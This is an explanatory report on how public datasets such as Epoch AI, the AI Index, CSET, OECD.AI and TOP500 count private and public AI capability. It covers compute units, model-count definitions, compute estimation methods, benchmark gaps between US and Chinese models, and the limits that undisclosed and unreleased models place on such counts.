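# How private and public AI capability is counted, and what the counts miss

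## What is being counted and who counts it

Comparisons of the AI capability of companies and governments rely on a few public datasets. Five recur in policy debates: those of Epoch AI, a research nonprofit; the AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford University; CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University; OECD.AI, the AI observatory of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries; and the TOP500, a ranking of supercomputers. People cite them as evidence that companies are far ahead of governments. Whether the figures support that claim depends on what the compilers count and where they get their numbers.

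None of the five directly measures AI capability, meaning what an organization could do with the AI it has, and no such measure exists. The closest is a benchmark, a standard set of tasks on which researchers score a model, but it evaluates the model rather than the organization using it. The score is the same whether one analyst uses the model or fifty thousand do, and a model that its developer keeps in-house usually has no public score. Capability also depends on resources such as chips, skilled staff and data, which are often commercial or state secrets.

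Researchers count model releases, chip sales, data centers (the buildings that house the chips), scientific papers, patents, government contracts and spending as stand-ins for capability, because these leave a public trace and should go together with it. They track capability only loosely, since the research in a paper may never have led to a working system and software bought under a contract may sit unused. Counts of data centers are even looser measures. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), puts 5,427 data centers in the United States, 529 in Germany and 449 in China, which would place Germany ahead of China if the counts were read as a ranking of AI capability. The report warns that such counts ignore the buildings' size, computing capacity and level of use.

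### Owning, hosting, using, having access

"Holding" is ambiguous too. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, gets almost all of its computing power from cloud companies, mainly Google and Amazon, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). If a government agency subscribes to Claude and its requests run on Amazon's chips in an Indiana data center, the holder of the capability could be the agency, Anthropic or Amazon.

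| Sense of holding | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Own | Have title to the chips or the model, or control them | Amazon owns the chips, Anthropic the model |
| Host | Have the hardware on one's site or territory | Amazon's site, and the United States as a country |
| Use | Run work on the chips or the model | Anthropic uses the chips, the agency uses the model |
| Have access | Be able to call on it, on someone else's terms | The agency and every other paying customer |

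The agency barely appears in the usual data. A list of released models credits the model to Anthropic. Epoch AI's ownership figures assign rented capacity to the cloud company rather than the lab renting it, so the chips are counted as Amazon's. A map of sites counts the same chips under the United States. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which located about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI supercomputers in that country, adds that location need not determine who uses the machines. A state that rents all its chips and models would therefore appear in these counts to have none. Only a record of contracts or spending might show the agency.

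It would be just as wrong to credit the agency with everything Claude can do, because the supplier can limit the service, change its price or end it, and the agency's rivals may be paying for the same model.

Companies, too, can use far more or far less computing capacity than they own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much capacity five leading developers used at the end of 2025. Its median estimate for Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, is about a third of what Google owned according to Epoch's ownership figures, with a plausible range from a fifth to a half. OpenAI, which owned very few chips, probably used slightly more than DeepMind.

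### Compute, FLOP and the H100-equivalent

Compute is the capacity used to train AI models (adjust them on data) or to run them afterwards (inference). Its basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers. Training compute is measured in total FLOP, while chip speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOPS). The two are easy to confuse because their abbreviations differ by one letter.

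Chips differ so much in speed that a bare number of chips means little. Epoch therefore converts them into H100-equivalents (H100e), after the H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia began shipping in late 2022:

H100e = number of chips × peak 8-bit operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10^15)

"8-bit" means that the chip stores each number in eight binary digits, a coarse format that most large training runs now use. The divisor is the H100's own peak speed. Nvidia's data sheet gives 3.958 × 10^15 operations per second, which assumes the chip can skip many zeros in the calculation. Epoch AI halves that figure because most training runs cannot do this. One H100 running at full speed for a day would perform about 1.7 × 10^20 operations, though real workloads achieve fewer.

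Google's TPUv7, Epoch AI's example, performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so one million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100e. A slower chip counts as a fraction of an H100e. The Siyuan 590, from the Chinese designer Cambricon, has a reported peak of 512 trillion operations per second, or 0.26 H100e. Epoch estimates that Cambricon sold about 110,000 of them in 2025, or roughly 29,000 H100e. If a chip cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch uses its 16-bit speed.

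H100e is a convenient but crude unit, based on chips' rated peak speed and ignoring memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI acknowledges in the notes to its database of computing clusters (large groups of linked chips) that H100e "isn't a well defined measurement" and works best for machines built since about 2021. A fleet's capacity also depends on the job. In November 2026, Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold.

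Comparisons between firms and states also depend on which scale is used. Frontier, the US Department of Energy's supercomputer at Oak Ridge, has 37,632 AI chips but counts as only 7,283 H100e, about a fifth of an H100 per chip. Its designers built it for scientific simulation, which needs high-precision arithmetic that the H100e formula does not count. The TOP500 ranks machines by that kind of arithmetic. There is no fixed conversion rate between the two scales, and government machines tend to look better on the TOP500.

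### Who compiles the figures

Epoch AI publishes the widest set of counts, covering models, chip sales, chip owners, chip users, clusters and data centers. Donations provide most of its funding. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists about $48 million from one philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving, since June 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. The $48 million is more than 90% of the donations for which the page gives an amount. Epoch also works on projects with companies that appear in its counts, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks.

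The AI Index compiles other people's data on models, research, investment, policy and public opinion into an annual report. Stanford HAI runs it under a steering committee of mostly academics, with industry members such as James Manyika of Google and Jack Clark of Anthropic. On funding, an unofficial summary, Business Data Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), lists the supporting partners as Google, OpenAI, the US National Science Foundation, Open Philanthropy, Quid and Infosys.

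The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), part of Georgetown's School of Foreign Service, studies papers, patents, chip supply chains and procurement. CSET (2026) describes an analysis of nearly 3,000 AI-related defense contract awards in China, a type of record that shows what a state buys. In 2021 CSET announced that a larger grant from its main funder, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), had taken its total funding past $100 million over five years.

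OECD.AI is part of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which its member governments finance. It collects what governments report about their own AI policies and maps where cloud companies offer AI chips for rent.

The TOP500 is the oldest of the five. Its editors have published a list of the 500 most powerful computer systems twice a year since 1993, ranked by speed on a test called Linpack (Berkeley Lab, *TOP500 Supercomputing Sites*). According to TOP500, the editors are affiliated with Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (a US government laboratory), the University of Tennessee and the German company Prometeus. A machine at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, China, holds first place on the newest list, released on November 16 (TOP500, 2026).

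### Why agreement between them can be worthless

Two of the five sources, Stanford HAI's AI Index and Epoch, are not fully independent. The Index uses Epoch's counts of notable models (a list that Epoch selects by hand), estimates of training compute, chip performance data and figure for global computing capacity. The Index reports that industry produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and Epoch's database shows much the same, but this is one observation rather than two. The Index's count of data centers comes from a different source, the data company Cloudscene.

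Figures that seem to disagree can also be versions of the same estimate. The AI Index gives 17.1 million H100e as the world's capacity at the end of 2025, while Epoch has since put cumulative sales at around 20 million. The second figure comes from a later state of the same running estimate, so there is no reason to average the two.

Epoch's datasets also depend on one another. Epoch estimates chip sales largely from vendors' revenue and prices, divides those chips among owners, and then uses the ownership figures to guess which chips are in a given data center when nobody has disclosed them. An error in the prices can therefore affect both the ownership and data center figures. According to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation*, Epoch's list of clusters draws partly on existing lists of supercomputers, so a match with the TOP500 on government machines is probably weak confirmation too.

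Coefficient Giving is Epoch's main donor, was CSET's main funder in 2021, and is listed under its old name as a partner of the AI Index. Sharing a funder matters less than sharing data, because CSET's analysts still built their own collection of Chinese procurement documents. But the field is small, and the same funder and companies turn up repeatedly.

### Four kinds of error

The most obvious error in a count is a missing item. As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its survey of data centers covered 46% of the world's working AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. The true total would then be about 2.2 times the surveyed amount, with a range of 1.3 to 3.3 times across that interval. Some items are missing because they fall outside a count's scope. According to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), the chip-user estimates so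 far cover only large US developers, so they include no Chinese labs or governments.

Missing items do not necessarily distort a comparison between firms and states. If a dataset includes the same share of both, the ratio survives however low that share is. What matters is unequal coverage:

true ratio = counted ratio × (coverage of states ÷ coverage of firms)

Suppose a count shows firms ahead of states by ten to one, but it includes 80% of what firms have and only 40% of what states have. The real lead is then five to one. For firms and states to be equal, the count's coverage of states would have to be a tenth of its coverage of firms.

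A wrong or vague sector label moves an item between the private and public counts. Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for computing projects that governments outside the United States support or promote, which made up around 15% of its AI sales in 2025. Epoch AI points out that companies, rather than governments, appear to own most of this computing capacity. Epoch's own category "China" likewise means buyers in China, not the Chinese government. The AI Index has no government category. It sorts models into industry, academia, collaborations between the two, and "other", so a model that a government built by itself would have to go into "other", which contained two models in 2025. Epoch's cluster database assigns sector by owner. It gives a sector for 473 of 482 records, but only 284 records name any users.

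Undisclosed values cause a subtler problem because they are not missing at random. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped publishing the parameter counts of several of their largest models (parameters are the numbers that training adjusts). Reported counts have therefore stayed near one trillion for three years, which Stanford HAI thinks probably understates real growth. An average of only the disclosed figures represents the less secretive developers. Estimates can fill the gaps, but their ranges are wide. Epoch's estimate of Google DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025 runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100e.

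The last kind is time lag, which can make a count too high or too low. Sales figures overstate what owners can use on a given day, because some of the chips sold may not be running yet. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* roughly calculates that, of the roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were in operation if installation takes one quarter and about 12 million if it takes two. Published totals go out of date quickly and can then be too low. In the AI Index's series, global capacity rises by 3.9 million H100e in the third quarter of 2025 but by only 0.5 million in the fourth, probably because the Nvidia revenue data behind the estimate stopped in October.

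Capacity is growing between 2.6-fold and 3.3-fold a year, so a total that is twelve months old covers well under half of what exists. The delay understates the faster-growing side more, so if firms' compute is growing faster than states', an old snapshot makes the firms' lead look too small.

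## Counts of released models and the definition of a frontier model

The AI Index reports that industry produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, which is the clearest evidence that companies dominate AI. The figure comes from Epoch AI's database, so its meaning depends on how models get into the database and how Epoch labels them.

### How Epoch finds and labels models

Epoch AI's staff find models by reading literature reviews, highly cited conference papers, older datasets and announcements from leading labs. They also take suggestions from outsiders and run an automated web search for new models every week. According to *Inclusion*, Epoch AI's page of rules, a prominent release usually has an entry within days, but a less prominent one can take months.

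The database's entry requirements are low. A model must contain a learning component, someone must have trained it, and there must be "reliable documentation of its existence". Epoch AI's *Records*, which describes the database's fields, gives a total of 3,731 models. Coverage is best for language and vision models since 2018 and worse for specialized fields such as audio. The database could therefore miss government models in particular, if the models governments build for themselves are mostly specialized.

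Epoch marks 1,128 of the models, or 30%, as notable. Any one of these grounds is enough:

- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is higher
- more than one million monthly users
- the best performance of its time on a task of genuine interest, normally shown on a recognized benchmark
- historical significance of the same order
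- the judgment of Epoch's staff that the model is just as notable

Most of these criteria depend on publicity. A model that an intelligence service trained for its own analysts would have no citations, no public benchmark score and far fewer than a million users. It could qualify on cost, but only if someone had documented the cost. The cost threshold also rises as training gets more expensive. If the most expensive model so far had cost $500 million, the threshold would be $5 million.

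The listed criteria are not entirely settled. On the database's main page, Epoch AI gives a citation threshold of 1,000 rather than 5,000, which would presumably include more university papers.

Epoch assigns each model a sector according to where its authors work. A model counts as "industry" if they work for private companies, "academia" if they work at universities or similar institutions, and a collaboration if at least 30% come from each side. The AI Index credits a model to every country where at least one author's institution is located, so a model developed jointly by American and Chinese institutions adds one to both countries' totals.

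### The result for 2025

Of the eight notable models that did not come from industry, five came from industry-academia collaborations, one came from academia and two were classed as "other", according to Stanford HAI. Of all 95 notable models, 50 came from the United States, 30 from China and five from South Korea. The United Kingdom, France, Canada and Hong Kong had one each. OpenAI (19), Google (12) and Alibaba (11) together account for 44% of the 95.

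Stanford HAI cautions that the dataset is hand-picked, so it is not a census of AI models or a map of all development, and that country totals can count multinational teams twice. The data are also a snapshot from February 12, 2026, and Epoch keeps adding older models. The Index found fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024, but many lesser-known 2025 releases may not have been added within six weeks of the year's end, so part of the fall may disappear.

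The number of models is a poor guide to a developer's strength. OpenAI had 19 notable models in 2025 and Anthropic had seven, yet in March 2026 Anthropic's best model ranked above OpenAI's on the public leaderboard that Stanford HAI uses. For a family of related models, Epoch prefers to list only the version that used the most compute, but it also includes others that are notable in their own right. A company that releases frequent updates therefore gets more entries.

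### Where a government's model would go

Epoch's documentation omits government from its list of possible sectors, which consists of industry, academia, two kinds of collaboration between them, research collectives and nonprofits. Yet GDELT Cloud's *AI models catalog*, the manual of a paid service that passes Epoch's data on to subscribers, lists "Government" as a searchable category, so the label seems to exist in the data and to be dropped later. Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* puts every combination of organization types with fewer than 20 notable models into "Other", which probably includes government teams.

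The AI Index's count for 2025 includes two models under "other." One is presumably from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that had one notable model that year, so probably no more than one is a government's. None of the 20 developers that the Index names for 2025 is a government laboratory, though one with a single model could have missed the cutoff.

At least one model made by a government body appears elsewhere in Epoch's data. Epoch AI's *Falcon-180B* is the entry for a language model that the Technology Innovation Institute released in September 2023. The institute is part of the Abu Dhabi government's Advanced Technology Research Council, according to OSAI Index's *Falcon*. The institute is neither a company nor a university, so it has no obvious place in Epoch's documented categories.

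The existing labels can also hide a state's part in a model. Tsinghua University in China, which contributed to four notable models in 2025, and the University of Illinois, which contributed to three, are both public. The "industry" label does not show who owns a company. The Saudi state owns most of Aramco, an oil company that has trained a large language model.

A generous upper estimate of the public share for 2025 is eight of 95 models, or 8%, counting every academic, joint and "other" model as a government's. The share would be higher if state-owned companies made any of the 87 industry models, but no state holds a majority of any of the 15 companies on the Index's list.

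### A share of published models

The need for documentation probably matters more than the labels. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) confirms that the dataset leaves out models nobody has publicly disclosed. A model the public cannot use may still be included, with the access type "unreleased", if its developer has described it. Industry's 92% is therefore a share of publicly disclosed models.

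A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that governments built *x* models in 2025 as important as those on the list and kept them all secret, while companies kept none. Industry's share of the true total would be

87 ÷ (95 + *x*)

Ten secret government models would lower companies' share from 92% to 83%. Governments would have had to build 79 secret models, almost as many as companies published, to lower it to half. Any models that companies kept secret would raise the share again.

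In the same report, Epoch wrote that the largest models at any given time are probably publicly known, but that smaller ones may not be. This assumption is reasonable for companies that need customers and investors, but weaker for a state, which may have reasons to hide its best model.

### What counts as a frontier model

Arguments about who leads in AI are usually about "frontier" models rather than notable ones. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) defines the term as most people use it, to mean the most capable models at a given time. Laws and datasets need a more precise definition, and most of them base it on training compute.

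| Class | Rule | Does the line move? |
|---|---|---|
| Notable (Epoch) | Any one of the six grounds above | Partly |
| Large-scale (Epoch) | More than 10^23 FLOP | No |
| Frontier (Epoch) | Among the top 10 by training compute at release | Yes |
| Systemic risk (EU AI Act) | More than 10^25 FLOP, or chosen by EU officials | Only if officials change it |
| Frontier (California's SB 53) | More than 10^26 FLOP | No |
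| Top at release | Best or near-best benchmark score when it came out | Yes |

New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold as California's law. Sexton points out that neither state law explicitly allows a model below the threshold to be designated for its capabilities, as the EU's rules do.

Epoch AI has published two definitions of its frontier class. *Data on AI Models* (2025) gives the top 10 rule, but the description of the database's fields gives a top 5 rule and a count of 138 models. A reference to "Epoch's frontier models" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the rule.

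A fixed threshold and a moving one diverge quickly. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, used an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the EU's threshold is about half the compute used for a model that is now more than three years old. The first model that Epoch AI placed above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028, a group large enough that it will include many ordinary models.

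Some government hardware could also reach these thresholds. The US Department of Energy's Frontier supercomputer (7,283 H100e) would need roughly 20 days for 10^25 FLOP and 200 days for 10^26 if it ran at 40% of its peak speed, about what Meta achieved when it trained Llama 2. The machine has many other users, and large training runs also take data and specialized staff. Still, the absence of government models above the EU's threshold does not prove that governments lack the chips to train them.

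### The recount

The table below applies each definition for which a breakdown is available. The 10^25 and 10^26 rows use a list of 33 named models that Epoch AI compiled in mid-2025, with each model assigned to the country where its developer is headquartered. The top row uses Stanford HAI's broad count, which includes every publicly documented release in Epoch's database, however small.

| Definition | Period | Models | US | China | From companies |
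|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any documented release | To end of 2025 | 3,685 | 1,618 (44%) | 849 (23%) | Not given |
| Notable | 2025 | 95 | 50 (53%) | 30 (32%) | 87 (92%) |
| More than 10^25 FLOP | To mid-2025 | 33 | 26 (79%) | 4 (12%) | 33 (100%) |
| More than 10^26 FLOP | To mid-2025 | 2 | 2 (100%) | 0 | 2 (100%) |
| Sexton's list of current frontier models | May 2026 | 7 | 5 (71%) | 1 (14%) | 7 (100%) |

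The total of 3,685 is the sum of the Index's regional figures, so it may count some multinational models more than once.

Among published models, companies dominate wherever one draws the frontier. They account for 92% of notable models and 100% under every stricter definition. The only entry with a state owner is Aramco's model, at an estimated 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If Aramco counted as part of the Saudi state, companies would still account for 97% of the models above the EU's threshold.

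Country shares depend on the definition used. The American share rises from 44% of all releases to 79% of those above 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold. China's rises from 23% to 32% and then falls to 12%. Someone can therefore make China look close behind by citing the notable models, or far behind by citing the EU's threshold.

The shares differ partly because the counts cover different periods. China's total rose from 151 models in 2022 to 849 in 2025, so more than four-fifths of its releases came in the last three years. A running total that goes back further therefore gives China a lower share than a count of 2025 alone. The 10^25 list omits everything after mid-2025.

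Stanford HAI considers the broad count conservative for several regions, because developers there document their models less systematically. It finds that the count leaves out the smaller language models of sub-Saharan Africa altogether, although researchers have published several. The 10^23 line falls between the broad count and the notable models. In May 2025 at least 324 models were probably above it, and Epoch considered only 156 of them notable. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) uses Epoch's list for that line, with the same double counting of multinational teams, and warns that secretive developers' models may be missing.

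### How firm the counts above 10^25 FLOP are

Few large developers publish their training compute, so Epoch AI had to estimate most of the 33 values. If it knows the size of a model and its training data, or the chips used and the training time, it can calculate the compute. Otherwise, it often estimates compute from benchmark scores, using a curve fitted to models whose compute is known.

Epoch tested this method by leaving out models with known values and estimating those values from the remaining models. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it.

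Only nine of the 33 estimates have Epoch's "high-precision" label. Six of those models are American and three are Chinese, so counting only them would put the US at 67% and China at 33%. The table shows 79% and 12% because it also includes models from American developers that disclose little, above all OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. These models very probably belong above the line, since they match or beat GPT-4, but the evidence for this is indirect.

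Epoch also lists 22 models that it believes fall below 10^25 FLOP, though it cannot rule out that they exceed it. They include the Chinese video models Kling and Seedance. If all 22 exceeded the threshold, the two countries would be level at 26 each if all were Chinese, and the US share would be 87% if all were American. Neither extreme is likely, but a country ranking based on this list is very uncertain. At 10^26 FLOP there are only two models, too few for a meaningful percentage. One of them, Claude Opus 4, probably used between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, so it could be on either side of that threshold.

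Another option is to add up compute instead of counting models. Of the 33 models, 25 have a numerical compute estimate. American models account for 90% of that compute and Chinese models for 7%. Grok-3 alone accounts for 37%. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* applies this weighting to Epoch's notable models year by year and splits each multinational model equally between its countries, which avoids the double count. In its latest figures, from August 2026, the United States and China account for nearly all of the compute.

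### What benchmark scores add

Training compute is an input, and developers differ in how much capability they get from it. Benchmarks test the resulting models. They are also the basis for the last definition in the list above, which counts a model as frontier if it ranks among the top models at release.

By that definition, every frontier model since 2023 has been American. This is based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates by combining many benchmarks into a single score. Chinese models have trailed the leader by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. Which American model leads can depend on the subject. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 overall, by 166 to 164, but trailed it in software engineering, by 164 to 167, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

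A well-known figure suggests a much closer race. Stanford HAI put the gap between the best American and the best Chinese model at 2.7% in March 2026 and described it as effectively closed. The figure is based on scores from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 and Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, from the Chinese company ByteDance, scored 1,464.

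The percentage means little, because Arena's scale, like the Elo ratings in chess, has no natural zero. If Arena took 1,000 points off every model, the votes would be the same but the gap would become 8.4%. Only the difference of 39 points carries information. By the usual Elo formula, the chance that a voter prefers the American model is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

Voters would prefer the model's answer about 56 times in 100. That edge is small, but it measures which answers people like, and two models of quite different ability can both answer easy questions well.

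Newer figures for the gap between US and Chinese models differ widely. In October 2026, Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis based on LiveBench, another benchmark. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model 83.4, a gap of about 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year. A month later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 points on it and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, a gap of 28%.

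New models and the choice of test each explain some of the difference. Artificial Analysis revised its index in late October. 祁 (2026) writes in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, a Chinese commentary on the American lead, that the new version has more research tasks, real software engineering and questions that are not public. The same Kimi model ranked fourth in the world under the old version and twelfth under the new one. 祁, who runs an AI business, thinks the harder test is fairer because it measures the long, complex work that people now want from AI.

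The gap between models is steadier when measured in months than in points. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026 and found it about eight months behind the leading American models, although DeepSeek had presented it as roughly level with them. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and that Artificial Analysis's index at the time showed a roughly constant gap, while CAISI found a widening one. But eight months is close to Epoch AI's average of seven and to Tom's Hardware's upper estimate of nine for late 2026. A lag of six to nine months fits most of this evidence. Epoch AI reports that the leading ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so a seven-month lag corresponds to about eight points.

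Benchmarks also have faults that affect every comparison. Stanford HAI cites a review that found invalid questions in all nine tests it examined, from 2% of the questions in one mathematics test to 42% in another, GSM8K. Developers may have trained a model on the test questions, and on Arena they may be able to try several private versions and publish the best.

A bigger problem for comparing companies with states is that the rankings leave out most in-house models, whether a ministry or a company built them. The leading American and Chinese models in these rankings are all company products, so the gap between them is weak evidence of what AI either government has.

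Falcon-180B is one of the few government-made models with a public score. On its release in 2023, it ranked sixth of the 23 models that Epoch was tracking, which shows that a state institute could then publish a model near the frontier. It now ranks 213th of 248, with a score of 107 against a best of 173. Much of that fall is due to three years of progress across the field.

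## Undisclosed and unreleased models

Epoch AI's lists record what developers publish, and the largest developers publish less than they used to. They withhold details of the models they release, so outsiders have to estimate training compute. These developers also keep some models unreleased.

### What the leading developers withhold

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most compute-intensive models, according to Stanford HAI. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without training code and four with open-source training code. In 2020 the two groups were about the same size.

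The gaps are harder to fill when companies sell access through an API, an interface that lets customers send requests to a model on someone else's servers. Customers see only the model's answers, so they can't count its parameters as they could with a model that is free to download. APIs were the most common form of release in 2025, used for 45 of the 95 models.

The most systematic record of this secrecy is a yearly scorecard by researchers at Stanford and other universities. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators: 34 on what goes into a model (data, compute, labor), 30 on the model itself and 36 on its use after release. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then contest their scores, and doing so raised the average score by about ten points.

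The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025 (40.69, rounded down), partly because the test changed. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, 36 were reworked and only nine were unchanged. The researchers deliberately made several indicators stricter. The group of companies also changed, and all four newcomers scored low: 32 for DeepSeek, 26 for Alibaba and 14 each for xAI and Midjourney. Without them, the 2025 average would be 49, so they account for about half of the fall.

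Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, disclosed its training compute in 2024 (6 × 10^23 FLOP) and withheld it in 2025. Only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%. The 2025 edition seems to be the latest, since Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still reported its results in October 2026.

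For comparing firms and states, the compute scores matter more than the overall average. Companies met an average of 26% of the nine compute indicators. IBM and Writer, which build models for businesses, met all nine, DeepSeek met four, and OpenAI and Anthropic met none. Wan and colleagues note that developers are most secretive about the models that probably used the most compute. Counts of frontier models therefore have the least data on the companies that matter most to them.

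The scorecard also provides little information about public-sector AI, because it covers only companies and leaves out government developers. One indicator is whether a company discloses a model's five largest government contracts, which would show some of what states use, but companies met only 29% of the indicators in that group.

### Estimating training compute from outside

Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes three ways to work out training compute when a developer does not report it. The first starts from the hardware:

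training compute = chips × seconds × peak operations per second per chip × utilization

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves, typically 30% to 50% in large runs. Chips lose the rest while waiting for data from memory or other chips.

OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, shows how the uncertainties combine. OpenAI has not published the model's training compute. From satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona and other evidence, Epoch AI estimated that the training run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. Epoch used those ranges to estimate the cost of the run, but they can also be used to estimate its compute. The table assumes 16-bit arithmetic, for which an H100's peak speed is 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second. The middle column is the geometric mean of the other two.

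| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 40,000 | 63,000 | 100,000 |
| Days | 90 | 122 | 165 |
| Utilization | 30% | 39% | 50% |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 0.9 × 10^26 | 2.6 × 10^26 | 7.1 × 10^26 |

The result could be wrong by a factor of almost three in either direction, though the extremes are unlikely because all three inputs would have to be at their lowest or highest together. In another analysis, Epoch AI assumed 15% to 35% utilization for the main phase of training, which would lower the middle estimate to 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. If OpenAI used 8-bit arithmetic, the peak speed would double. This calculation suggests that GPT-4.5 probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP, but it is not one of the two models above that level on Epoch's mid-2025 list.

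Epoch prefers a second method, counting operations, when it has the data, because this needs no guess about utilization. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct itself. So, for one pass through the data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Alibaba reported that Qwen-2.5 72B has 72.7 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens. Multiplying the two numbers together and then by six gives an estimate of its training compute, 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the calculation counts only the active ones.

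As a last resort, Epoch infers a model's compute from its benchmark scores. It fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each benchmark, then reads off the compute that corresponds to the model's score. This method put Qwen-2.5 72B's compute at almost twice the true figure.

The method assumes that the unknown model turns compute into capability about as efficiently as the models behind the curve, which new techniques can make false. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 was better at many tasks despite using less compute. OpenAI had put more effort into post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to reason through problems, and Epoch thinks such methods can reduce the compute needed in the first stage roughly tenfold. A curve based on older models would have given a higher compute estimate for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5.

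Each entry in the database has a confidence label that stands for a 90% range:

- Confident: within a factor of 3
- Likely: within a factor of 10
- Speculative: within a factor of 31

Epoch AI labels its estimate of GPT-4's training compute, 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, as speculative because it rests on secondhand reports about the chips and the training time. Taken literally, the label means the true figure could be anywhere from 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The top of that range is not believable, because it exceeds the roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP used more than two years later for xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI has described as the largest known training run. The labels are broad categories, and the true uncertainty about a well-studied model is probably smaller than its label implies.

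Errors in these estimates carry over into any figures calculated from them. Epoch AI, working partly from vague statements by xAI, estimates that training Grok 4 emitted about 150,000 tons of CO₂ equivalent. The AI Index estimates 72,816 tons.

### Why the American lead in compute is uncertain

Stanford HAI finds that American models use more training compute than Chinese ones, but warns that the comparison for recent years "cannot be fully substantiated" because American developers have not reported their compute. Epoch can count the training operations for DeepSeek and Alibaba models because both companies publish model files and the size of their training data. For leading American models, it often has to estimate compute from reports about hardware or from benchmark scores.

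Estimating compute from benchmark scores also makes the argument partly circular. For a comparison of the two countries in early 2025, Epoch AI inferred the compute of 11 models from their scores, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If American models score higher, this method will assign them more compute, even if better techniques explain the difference. A lead in estimated compute then partly reflects the lead in benchmark scores, so the two are not independent evidence.

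The size of the American lead is more doubtful than its existence. The American share of compute above the EU's threshold is 90% and the Chinese share is 7%, a ratio of about 13 to one. If every American estimate were three times too high and every Chinese one correct, the ratio would still be more than four to one. Estimates that share a method can all be wrong in the same direction, but eliminating the lead would take an average error of about 13 times, far larger than the errors Epoch found when it tested the method.

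### Models that companies hold back

Some models are in use before the public can get them. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. Its research system ran a non-public Anthropic model and found the proof on the third day, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). Public rankings therefore omitted a model that was already producing new mathematics and was available to at least one company besides Anthropic.

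The same month, OpenAI limited its cybersecurity model to vetted users, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026) reported. A restricted model like this can still be counted as "unreleased" if its developer describes it publicly.

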